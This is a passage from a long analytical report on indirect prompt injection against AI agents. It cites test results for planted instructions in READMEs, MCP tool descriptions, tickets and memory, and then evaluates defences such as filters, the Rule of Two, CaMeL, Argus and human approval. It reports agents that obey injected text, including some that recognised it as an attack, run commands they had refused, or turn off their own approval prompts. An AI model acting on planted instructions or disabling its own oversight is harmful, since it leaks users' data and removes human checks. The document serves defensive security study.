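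One per cent of prompts is more than a thousand times the rate of eight web pages per million. The figures don't contradict each other, because Khodayari and colleagues counted pages after reviewing the matches, while Check Point counted prompts that its software had flagged.

Some planted text has reached AI products. Check Point Research cites a Microsoft finding of 50 cases, from 31 companies, of instructions hidden in "Summarize with AI" links. Clicking a link led the user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. These were legitimate businesses trying to get better recommendations, but an attacker could reach an assistant's memory the same way.

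### Instructions in software documentation

Success rates in tests measure how often an attack works once an agent is already reading the attacker's text. For *You Told Me to Do It*, Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 500 README files from GitHub. These files explain what a software project does and how to install it. The researchers added instructions to send a private file elsewhere, then had Anthropic's computer-use agent, running Claude Sonnet 3.7, follow the files to set up the software.

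An attack counted as successful only if private data reached an outside server. The highest success rate was 85 per cent. Direct commands worked better than polite suggestions, which the agent often treated as optional and skipped. Moving the instruction from the README to a linked page raised the success rate, but placing it more than two links deep lowered the rate.

The kind of action mattered more. An instruction to upload the file worked in six of seven trials when it was in the README itself, and in all seven when it was one or two links away. An instruction to email the file never worked in more than two of seven trials. With so few trials, one different result would shift a rate by 14 percentage points, but the gap between uploading and emailing is too large to be explained by one different result.

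The 85 per cent figure is a maximum for one agent running a model from early 2025, so it is a poor guide to current products. Kao and colleagues also tested four models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in a simulation. Between 46 and 79 per cent of attacks led the model to call a function that would have leaked data. No data left the simulation, so these rates can't be compared directly with the 85 per cent.

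People did no better at noticing the planted text. Kao and colleagues asked 15 people with technical backgrounds to each review three of the files for clarity, and none identified the instruction as suspicious. They might have done better if asked to look for security problems, but the task was fairly realistic, since developers usually read a README to learn how to install something.

### Eighteen models and twelve set-ups

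In a much larger and more recent test, *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) planted instructions in the material an MCP server sends to an agent, mostly in the descriptions of the server's tools. This attack requires the victim to have already connected the agent to the attacker's server, which is a bigger first step than filing a support ticket.

Researchers tried 45 attacks on 18 models in 12 set-ups on 22–24 July 2026. Eleven set-ups used a framework (a toolkit for building agents), and one used only OpenAI's programming interface. Each agent had an ordinary task, tools for reading files and making web requests, and access to a folder containing a planted secret.

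Overall, 22.9 per cent of the valid results were successes for the attacker, but this includes outcomes of very different seriousness.

| Strongest evidence of success | Results | Share of all valid results |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's test server received the secret | 255 | 2.8% |
| The server received a request without the secret | 487 | 5.3% |
| The agent made a harmful tool call, but no request reached the server | 1,371 | 14.9% |

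The 2.8 per cent probably understates the danger. In 1,067 of the results in the last row, the agent called a tool on the attacker's MCP server, which in the test only recorded the call. A real attacker would have received whatever the agent put in the call.

The choice of model made an enormous difference, as these nine of the 18 show.

| Model | Developer | Valid results | Attacks that succeeded |
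|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 530 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 527 | 1.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Google | 534 | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 354 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 530 | 14.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | OpenAI | 527 | 38.1% |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | 533 | 43.7% |
| Nova Pro | Amazon | 493 | 49.7% |

Anthropic's newer models did far better than its older ones, but Mistral's Large 3 failed about twice as often as Large 2. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of 19 models and 41,824 attack runs, similarly finds that greater capability doesn't by itself make a model resistant.

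In four of the ten successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model identified the text as a prompt injection but still followed its instructions. Khodayari and colleagues saw the same thing in six of their runs.

Low rates may overstate how well a model resists these attacks. Shaikh and Montaruli didn't measure whether each model could finish its task without an attack, so a model may have scored well partly because it was bad at using the tools. The 45 attacks were based on published techniques, so a developer may have trained its model on similar ones. The attacks were also the same for every model, and wording written for a particular target can work much better, as Forever Security's test on Claude Code showed.

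Some developers therefore hire outside testers who adapt their attacks. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the security company Gray Swan tests models with Shade, an AI agent trained to write planted instructions. These tests give a better idea of what a skilled attacker could do, but Shade was trained against Claude models, so the report warns against using Shade's results to compare models from different companies.

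### What AI companies report about their newest models

AI companies publish test results for new models in documents called system cards. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes it as the company's "most robust model to date" on an outside benchmark for indirect prompt injection. This compares Mythos 5.1 only with Anthropic's earlier models, so it doesn't mean attacks on Mythos 5.1 are rare in use.

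*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, points out that the previous version, Mythos 5, and its safeguards had instead become less effective at blocking prompt injection. Simula accuses Anthropic of reporting this quietly beneath a reassuring headline. It adds that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 reports comparable safety regressions.

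Simula's criticism seems to conflict with Shaikh and Montaruli's results, in which Fable 5 resisted attacks better than any other model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The most likely explanation is that the tests used different attacks. A model can get better at resisting published techniques and worse at resisting others, so a company shouldn't choose a model based on one ranking.

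There is less evidence about Google's models. The only Google model Shaikh and Montaruli tested was Gemma 3, an older model that anyone can download, and not one of the Gemini models in Google's own products. All three companies have released newer models since the July test. Anthropic's Fable 5.2, for instance, came out on 9 November.

### From one attempt to many

A low success rate can still be dangerous if the attacker can keep trying. Suppose each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chances of the next. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is:

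1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63 per cent

If each attempt independently had a 1 per cent chance of success, 69 attempts would give an attacker an even chance of succeeding at least once. Sending 100 emails or filing 100 tickets costs almost nothing, so a success rate that low would offer little protection on its own.

Real attempts aren't independent, however. Shaikh and Montaruli ran their whole test twice, and 93.5 per cent of the combinations of model, set-up and attack had the same result both times. If every combination had a 23 per cent chance of success in each run, only about two-thirds would have matched. So an attack that fails once will usually fail again if the attacker repeats it unchanged.

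Suppose, as an extreme case, that an attack always works on one of 100 companies and never works on the others. An attacker who picks one company at random has a 1 per cent chance of success, whether they try once or 100 times. An attacker who tries each of the 100 companies once is certain to succeed at one of them.

Attackers can also learn from failed attempts, which makes later ones more likely to work. Tenet's attacking agent, for example, reworded text that had been refused. Check Point Research describes another demonstration, in which a user with no special privileges sent an OpenClaw agent a series of ordinary messages that gradually filled its long-term memory with notes making the user seem trustworthy. The agent then ran a malicious command it had previously refused.

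Defenders can learn too. After a few strange tickets, a company might block the sender or switch off the agent, and a vendor might update its model. The 63 per cent figure follows from the 1 per cent rate if nobody learns and each attempt is independent, so the actual figure could be higher or lower.

### From one agent to a whole path

An attack on a company also has to get through several steps. Suppose the agent has a 50 per cent chance of reading the planted text, a 50 per cent chance of following it, and a 50 per cent chance of getting the resulting tool call past the company's checks. If these chances are independent, the whole path works this often:

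0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, or 12.5 per cent

The steps may not be independent either. Text written to look like routine business might be more likely to get through all three, because it matches employees' questions, seems reasonable to the model and resembles the calls that the checks normally allow. The whole path could work anywhere from 0 per cent of the time, if no attack got through all three steps, to 50 per cent, if the same attacks succeeded at every step. To calculate the true figure, a company would need the success rate at each step among attacks that had passed the earlier ones.

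Tests of a single agent rarely provide this, because most start partway along the path. Gray Swan replays a recorded session from the point where the agent encounters the planted text, so the test doesn't measure whether an attacker could get it there. Kao and colleagues start with an agent that is already following the poisoned README, and Shaikh and Montaruli start with a malicious server that is already connected.

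An attack's success depends just as much on what happens after the model's decision. Kao and colleagues gave their planted instructions to OpenDevin, another agent, which found the private file and issued the command to send it out. The attack failed only because OpenDevin's sandbox blocked outgoing traffic. Whether a test would have recorded this attack as a success therefore depends on whether it counted the model's decisions or stolen files.

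The software around a model can also change what the model does. Nine frameworks had almost the same average success rate, but the rate for one model, Llama 4 Maverick, varied by 36.5 percentage points across them. A company therefore can't assume that a model's published score applies to its own agent.

Still, the risk to a company is not always lower than a test suggests. There may be several paths to the same system, and the attacker needs only one to work. The attacker can also try a whole path repeatedly. If each attempt has a 12.5 per cent chance of success, ten independent attempts have a 74 per cent chance of at least one success.

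A company can estimate the chance that a single attempt succeeds by sending harmless planted text through its real ticket form or mailbox and recording how far it gets. To estimate how many incidents to expect in a year, it would also need to count attackers' attempts, which requires recognising the hostile messages among those it already receives.

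## Defences that break the path

Some defences try to keep planted text away from the model or stop the model from following it. Others assume the model will sometimes follow it and limit what the agent can then do. Limiting the agent has worked better in tests than warning the model, but it takes more work to set up and can stop the agent from finishing legitimate tasks.

### Filtering incoming text

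A filter scans text before the agent reads it and blocks anything that looks like a planted instruction. The EchoLeak email got past Microsoft's filter for Copilot because it read like ordinary work email. Replacing some letters with digits can also get instructions past a filter. When Hackett and colleagues tried this, commercial filters, including Microsoft's and Meta's, missed up to 100 per cent of the altered instructions, and the target model still followed them (cited in Kashyap, Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026, *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*).

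Kashyap and colleagues also compared several defences on a GPT-5.1 agent with shell access. Without any defence, 2.7 per cent of the attacks failed. Putting markers around tool output and telling the model not to trust it left that figure unchanged, and telling the model to ignore instructions in tool output raised it only to 3.6 per cent. DataSentinel, which uses a separate trained model to filter out suspicious documents, stopped 22.2 per cent of the attacks but also raised a false alarm on 20.9 per cent of harmless tasks.

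GPT-5.1 was the most vulnerable of the four models in the study, so warnings might do more for a model that already resists most attacks. For a company, false alarms may be as big a problem as missed attacks, because a support desk can't accept losing a fifth of its customers' tickets. A filter keeps the agent from reading the attacker's text only when it detects that text, and it is worst at detecting attacks written in business-like language.

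### Hiding free text

For some tasks, the agent doesn't need to read anything a stranger wrote. An employee who asks the shop's assistant to summarise recent orders needs only dates, products and amounts. If the database tool returned just those fields, with a note that a comment exists, the instructions in the customer's comment would never reach the model. This is called masking. A programmer decides in advance which fields the agent may see, so the defence doesn't depend on recognising an attack.

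The remaining fields must be ones software can check, such as a date or a product code from a fixed list. A name or delivery address is also free text, so it could hold instructions. Orca's researchers fitted instructions into a cloud tag.

Masking is much less useful when the agent has to read the message to do its job, as with a support ticket. The company could have a separate model with no tools read the ticket, choose a category from a fixed list, and pass only that category to the main agent. An attacker could still cause the model to choose the wrong category. In Pandey and Bhujang's test on security logs, fixed answer formats made it harder to manipulate summaries but didn't prevent it entirely.

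Masking, where a company can use it, completely prevents the agent from reading the attacker's wording. But wrong answers in the permitted format still get through, as does text in any field the programmer forgot to mask.

### Training the model

AI developers train their models to ignore planted instructions. One published method, SecAlign, uses pairs of answers to train the model to prefer an answer that ignores a planted instruction over one that follows it. As Kashyap and colleagues note, this requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A company that uses a commercial model over the internet therefore has to rely on the vendor to do this training.

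Training can help a great deal, and it may explain why Anthropic's newest models did so well in Shaikh and Montaruli's test. But a low rate applies only to the wording used in the test. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* compares two forms of the same dangerous request, one blunt and one presented as necessary for the user's task.

| Model | Unauthorised calls after a blunt request | After a request that fitted the task |
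|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0% | 57.1% |
| Mistral Large | 2.7% | 45.9% |
| GLM-4.7 | 28.3% | 100% |
| Latam-GPT, in Spanish | 24% | 4% |

Latam-GPT is an exception, possibly because the test used a compressed version of the model that had to write its tool calls as plain text. All the attacks came from one researcher's collection, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. Still, a company that had tested Gemma only with blunt requests would have concluded it was safe.

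As David C argued, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, more training may never be enough to stop a language model from following planted instructions, because the model receives instructions and other text through the same channel. Training makes planted text less likely to change what an agent proposes, but a company choosing an agent today still has to plan for the times when it does.

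### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Designers can limit the damage by choosing which abilities to combine in one agent. An agent has what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta" if it has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can communicate externally. An attacker can use such an agent to steal data, and removing any one of the three prevents the theft.

Meta's "Rule of Two", from October 2025, extends this idea. Within a session, an agent should have no more than two of the following properties:

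- It processes input that the company can't trust.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

Meta's rule requires supervision, such as a person's approval, if a task needs all three properties. The third property is broader than Willison's, so the rule covers Tenet's attack on Cloudflare, in which the agent changed DNS records without needing to send any data out.

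Both rules depend on someone noticing every ability the agent has. A reviewer might have decided that Copilot couldn't communicate externally because it couldn't send email, but the page that displayed its answers could load images.

Two properties can also be enough for serious harm. Willison objected that an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things is dangerous even without private data. Cline's triage agent nearly fit this description, since it had a shell but direct access to only one secret.

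A further weakness appears when a company applies the rule to each agent separately. The two agents that share a wiki both pass.

| Property | Agent A, which summarises tickets | Agent B, which helps the IT department |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | Yes, public tickets | No, if the wiki counts as trusted |
| Sensitive access | No | Yes, staff accounts |
| Changes or external communication | Yes, it writes to the wiki | Yes, it changes accounts |

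Meta's rule applies to a single session, but a wiki page lasts for months and carries the outsider's text from agent A's session into agent B's. To apply the rule across sessions, the company has to treat the wiki as untrusted because agent A can write to it. Agent B then has all three of the rule's properties and needs supervision. The company also has to repeat this review whenever someone connects a new agent to the wiki.

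Research on defences has paid little attention to such delayed attacks. Chu (2026) classified 116 papers in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* and found no benchmark that tested attacks that build up across sessions. A defence's published score may therefore be a poor guide to whether it blocks the wiki path. Chu classified the papers alone, so the exact counts are less reliable than the overall pattern.

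Chu also argues that a control on one layer of a system can't detect an attack confined to another layer. Most of the documented attacks, however, pass through several layers, so a later check may still stop them, as when Forever's software blocked an installation that began with a text file.

An agent that strictly follows the Rule of Two cannot both read untrusted text and have the authority to do something serious with it. But untrusted text can still reach an agent with that authority if another agent has stored it in a trusted place.

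### Permission for a tool and permission for an action

If an agent needs all three properties, the company can check each tool call before it takes effect. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, published in June 2026 by the independent researcher David Mellafe Zuvic, sets out a threat model for this in which the agent's software and tools are trustworthy but the model is not. The attacker controls text that the model reads, such as an email, a ticket, the output of an earlier tool call or a message from another agent, but can't change the code, the tools or the company's policy.

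This model doesn't depend on why a harmful call occurs. The same check can refuse a payment request whether it results from a planted instruction or from a backdoor hidden in the AI model during training.

The paper also gives evidence that such requests are common, at least from low-cost models. When the planted text fitted the user's task, 12 low-cost models attempted the unauthorised action 60.3 per cent of the time on average, compared with 18.9 per cent for 15 flagship models. Their low cost makes the former attractive to companies for high-volume work such as customer support.

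In the public code the paper examines, LangChain and LangGraph look up the tool the model named, usually check that the inputs have the right format, and run the tool. LlamaIndex also finds the tool by name and passes it the model's values. The Stripe Agent Toolkit lets a company restrict which actions the agent can take and what its Stripe key allows, but within those limits it forwards the amount, customer and other values the model supplies. The audit did not cover Stripe's remote server, which may add more checks.

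A refund shows why these checks aren't enough. Suppose a customer paid £40 by card and wrote in the order comments that any refund should go to a new bank account. When an employee later asks the agent to process the day's returns, the agent reads the comment and proposes a £40 refund to the new account. After the toolkit's usual checks, ScopeGate, the paper's checking program, would handle the call roughly as follows.

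| Check | Question | Answer for this refund |
|---|---|---|
| Toolkit: tool access | May this agent issue refunds? | Yes |
| Toolkit: format | Are the amount and account number well formed? | Yes |
| ScopeGate: scope | Does the company's policy cover this tool? | Yes |
| ScopeGate: authorisation | Is the destination on the approved list? | No, so the program refuses |
| ScopeGate: money ceiling | Is the amount within the limit? | Not reached |
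| ScopeGate: repeat protection | Does the request have a trusted identifier, so that nobody pays it twice? | Not reached |

ScopeGate allows a call only if it passes every check, and refuses it if an error occurs. The approved destination must come from somewhere the model can't influence, such as the payment system's record of the original card.

In the paper's tests, ScopeGate refused all 48 unauthorised calls designed to evade it, for instance with invisible characters or look-alike letters. The tests had exposed a mistake in an earlier version, whose amount check accepted a special value meaning "not a number" because that value is never larger than the limit. In another test, an AI attacker saw the reason for each refusal and tried again over 40 rounds. It produced 29 valid but unauthorised calls, and ScopeGate refused them all.

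Zuvic built and tested ScopeGate alone, so independent tests would be more convincing. There is especially little evidence that it reliably allows legitimate calls. It allowed all ten in the main test, but a tool that wrongly refused one legitimate call in five would still allow all ten about 11 per cent of the time.

This kind of check adds a control outside the model, which most of the documented cases lacked. It works best for values that a company can list, such as accounts, addresses and amounts. It would not stop a customer from talking the agent into an undeserved refund to the original card, because the destination and amount would both be acceptable. It also would not stop the Jira attack, in which the assistant replies to the right customer and the harm is in what the reply contains.

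### Tracking where data came from

A defence can catch the Jira attack only if it tracks which parts of the reply came from internal records. CaMeL, published in 2025 by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, does this with two models and an interpreter. The first model sees the user's request but none of the outside text, and writes a short program for the task. The second extracts information from the outside text but can't call tools. The interpreter runs the program, records each value's source and who may see it, and checks this information before every tool call.

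If an engineer asked CaMeL to answer a ticket, it would write the plan before either of its models read the ticket. The customer's text could affect the answer's wording but couldn't add a search of internal records to the plan. If the plan already included such a search, the interpreter could still block a reply containing the results if the recipient wasn't allowed to read them.

Planning before reading makes an agent less flexible, because people often want it to read something and then decide what to do. In tests by CaMeL's developers on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks, agents completed 77 per cent of tasks with CaMeL and 84 per cent without it. Kashyap and colleagues found a larger drop in task completion with GPT-5.1, from 98.4 to 77 per cent. CaMeL stopped 54.8 per cent of the attacks in their test.

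That figure is surprisingly low for a system designed to give guarantees. This may be partly because some of the scenarios put the malicious instruction in the user's own request, which CaMeL trusts. The agents also worked through a shell, and a single shell command can do many things that a policy written for separate tools wouldn't anticipate. Kashyap and colleagues were also testing a competitor to their own system.

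FIDES, a Microsoft design from the same year, lets the model plan as it goes. Its software labels each piece of data with how much the company trusts it and who may see it. Untrusted text can stay hidden behind a placeholder, which the model can pass to a tool without reading the text. If the model does read it, the label on the model's whole context drops to untrusted, and the software can then refuse consequential tool calls. An agent that has to read a stranger's message before acting therefore loses some of the abilities it needs. Kashyap and colleagues didn't test FIDES, so their results don't show how it compares with CaMeL.

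Later projects have tried to make such controls easier to add to existing agents. According to Kashyap and colleagues, ActPlane (2026) enforces rules in the operating system, but the agent declares some of those rules while it runs, so planted text could influence them. ContractWarden (2026) avoids this by having a person authorise a contract for each task, which adds work for the user.

Tracking where data came from prevents planted text from determining the agent's actions or sending private data to the wrong reader, as long as the origin labels stay attached to the data and the policy is right. False information in a permitted field can still get through. If a customer falsely claims that a product is broken, the label will correctly identify the customer as the source, but the refund may still be a mistake.

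### A check inside the operating system

Argus, Kashyap and colleagues' own defence from November 2026, works in the kernel, the core of the operating system. A program on the agent's computer must make a request to the kernel before it can open a file or send data, no matter how an attacker words an instruction. Argus uses eBPF, a Linux feature for attaching monitoring and rules to these requests, so a company can add it without changing the agent.

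1. Argus records the task the user entered. It ignores instructions that arrive in files, web pages or tool output.
2. A language model that sees only the task lists the files and internet addresses it names, and what the user wants done with each. The company can also approve some addresses in advance, such as a software registry.
3. When a process started by the agent tries to send data, delete an older file or change something outside the working folder, Argus checks whether the task or the company's policy allows it.
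4. If neither clearly does, Argus holds the process, and another language model judges whether the action fits the task.
5. Unless that model approves with a confidence of at least 0.7, Argus kills the process. The agent keeps running and can try another way, but Argus ends the session after ten such interventions.

Argus also marks any process that opens a sensitive file, such as a list of passwords, and the mark follows the data into other files and programs. A marked process needs a further check before it can send data, even to a pre-approved address.

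The researchers tested four models on 126 attack scenarios with real shell commands. They ran each scenario five times and counted the attack as successful if it worked at least once.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without Argus | With Argus | Harmless tasks with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 38.9% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 27.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 4.7% |
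| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0% | 0% |

The paper's headline figure for Argus is an average defence success rate of 74.1 per cent, but this includes attacks that the models refused without its help. Argus reduced the attack success rate by an average of 28.6 percentage points, which is a better measure of its effect. The share of tasks completed fell by only 0.7 points on average.

With GPT-5.1, Argus stopped every attack that relied on running the attacker's command, but 80 per cent of those that used planted search results to send information out still worked. An unexpected program is easier to notice than a web request, because agents make web requests all the time. Argus relies on a language model's judgement in these less obvious cases, so it is still partly exposed to the weakness it guards against.

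Argus stopped attacks on GPT-5.1 in 77 of 126 scenarios, and CaMeL did so in 69. This is weak evidence that Argus is safer, because the difference is small and 15 of the scenarios were attempts to switch off Argus itself. Argus's lead in completed tasks, 98.2 per cent to CaMeL's 77 per cent, is much more persuasive.

Argus adds a check outside the model for agents that run commands on Linux, but it would be less useful in several of the cases described earlier. Cline's job put a stranger's issue title into the agent's prompt, so Argus might have accepted the attacker's command as part of the task. In the Jira attack, the theft happens on Atlassian's servers, and the kernel of the engineer's computer handles only a connection to an approved service. Kashyap and colleagues also acknowledge that Argus can't connect the actions of separate agents that communicate through shared storage, so the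 path through the wiki would stay open.

### Narrow, short-lived credentials

A company can also reduce what the agent's credentials allow. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends starting an agent with only basic, low-risk permissions and adding others when it first attempts something that needs them. In AppOmni's ServiceNow test, a credential that covered only the ticket the agent was handling would have blocked the theft of the other ticket.

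*Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, requires each server to reject tokens issued for any other server and not to pass a client's token to another service. It also recommends short-lived tokens. These measures limit what a thief can do with a stolen token and for how long. They would be most useful against attacks like the one on Cline, which relied on a long-lived npm token.

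Token expiry doesn't stop an attacker who is still working through the agent, because the agent can get a new token whenever it needs one. Narrow permissions do help at that stage, because they remove the agent's authority over systems it has no reason to use. But they can't remove the access its job requires, so a refunds agent with the narrowest possible credential can still issue refunds. The security guide's list of common mistakes includes relying on a token's permissions without a further check by the server.

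### Human approval

A person can provide that further check, if the software asks before each consequential action, as ServiceNow's supervised mode does.

People review approval requests less carefully when they get them constantly, a problem called approval fatigue. If every tool call needed approval, a support engineer who handles 50 tickets a day, with four calls for each, would get 200 requests. Almost all would be legitimate, so the engineer would soon learn to click "yes" without checking. The most obvious remedy is to ask less often. The software could let the assistant read tickets freely and ask only before it sends internal data to a customer.

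Even an attentive person can decide only from what the screen shows. For the £40 refund, a request might read "Refund £40 to account ending 4821", with the orders agent as the sender. The amount is right and a refund is due, so most employees would probably approve it. If the screen also showed that the account number came from a comment by the customer, and that the original payment came from a different account, the employee would have a reason to stop. The software can show this only if it has recorded where the number came from.

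The agent must also be unable to change the approval setting. Kashyap and colleagues describe a 2025 flaw in GitHub Copilot's agent mode, in which planted text led the agent to switch off confirmation requests by editing a settings file. The agent could then run the attacker's command without approval.

Approval puts a check outside the model on every action that triggers an approval request. It won't catch a plausible request whose origin is hidden, or an action that nobody thought to require approval for, such as loading an image.

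### What the July 2026 revision of MCP changes

Model Context Protocol (2026) announced a major revision of the MCP standard on 28 July. Its main purpose was to make large services easier to run, but it also closed some security gaps. The revision removes sessions, in which a server used an identifier to recognise a client from one request to the next. Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri point out in *The New MCP Specification* that anyone who stole the identifier could impersonate the user.

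Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) also lists new login rules. A client must check which service issued a login response, when the response includes that information, and must not reuse its credentials with a different service. These rules make it harder for a malicious login service to collect codes or tokens meant for a legitimate one. All of these changes address stolen or misdirected credentials, so they help more against identity movement than against semantic movement.

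Some of the other changes could help at the tool call. Each web request must now include the tool's name in a header, a label that a company's gateway can read without opening the whole message. A server can also have certain arguments copied into headers, so a gateway could check where a refund is going. Zavodchik and colleagues warn that an attacker could make the header differ from the message, so the gateway would need to check that the two match. Servers can also pause a call more easily to ask the user a question, and Supabase plans to use this to confirm queries that would delete data.

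The Model Context Protocol specification leaves important security decisions to developers. Its *Authorization* page (2026) makes authorisation optional. Its *Tools* page (2026) requires servers to have "proper access controls" but doesn't define what those are for a given tool. *Tools* also recommends, but doesn't require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call and that the software show the inputs first. Tool results can carry notes about their intended audience, priority and date of modification, but the page mentions no equivalent note for who wrote the text or how far to trust it. A later check would need both pieces of information.

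Developers also have to protect the handles that replace the session. A server that needs to store something between calls, such as a shopping basket, now gives the model a handle, a short string that the model includes in later calls. The specification describes a handle as "a name, not a capability". In Hardy's terms, it identifies the basket but gives no permission to use it, so the server should check the caller's permission every time. A server with no login can't do this, so anyone with the handle can use the basket. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts MCP, warns developers not to let a handle become a "magic token with unlimited power".

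Kale (2026) argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that planted text could lead an agent to reveal a handle, which an attacker could then use as a credential. This is a danger on servers that don't check who is calling, but the title makes it sound like a property of the standard. On a server that follows the guidance, a stolen handle is useless without the user's login. The check can't help if the attacker's text persuades the user's agent to misuse the user's own basket, because the caller and the handle both belong to the right person.

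Some developers will probably leave these checks out. Kale cites a scan from April 2026 that found 12,520 MCP services exposed to the public internet. In May, the US National Security Agency warned in its guidance that adoption had outpaced the protocol's security model. The July revision addresses part of that criticism, but a company could adopt it in full and still be vulnerable to the Jira attack, because every login and permission in that attack is valid.
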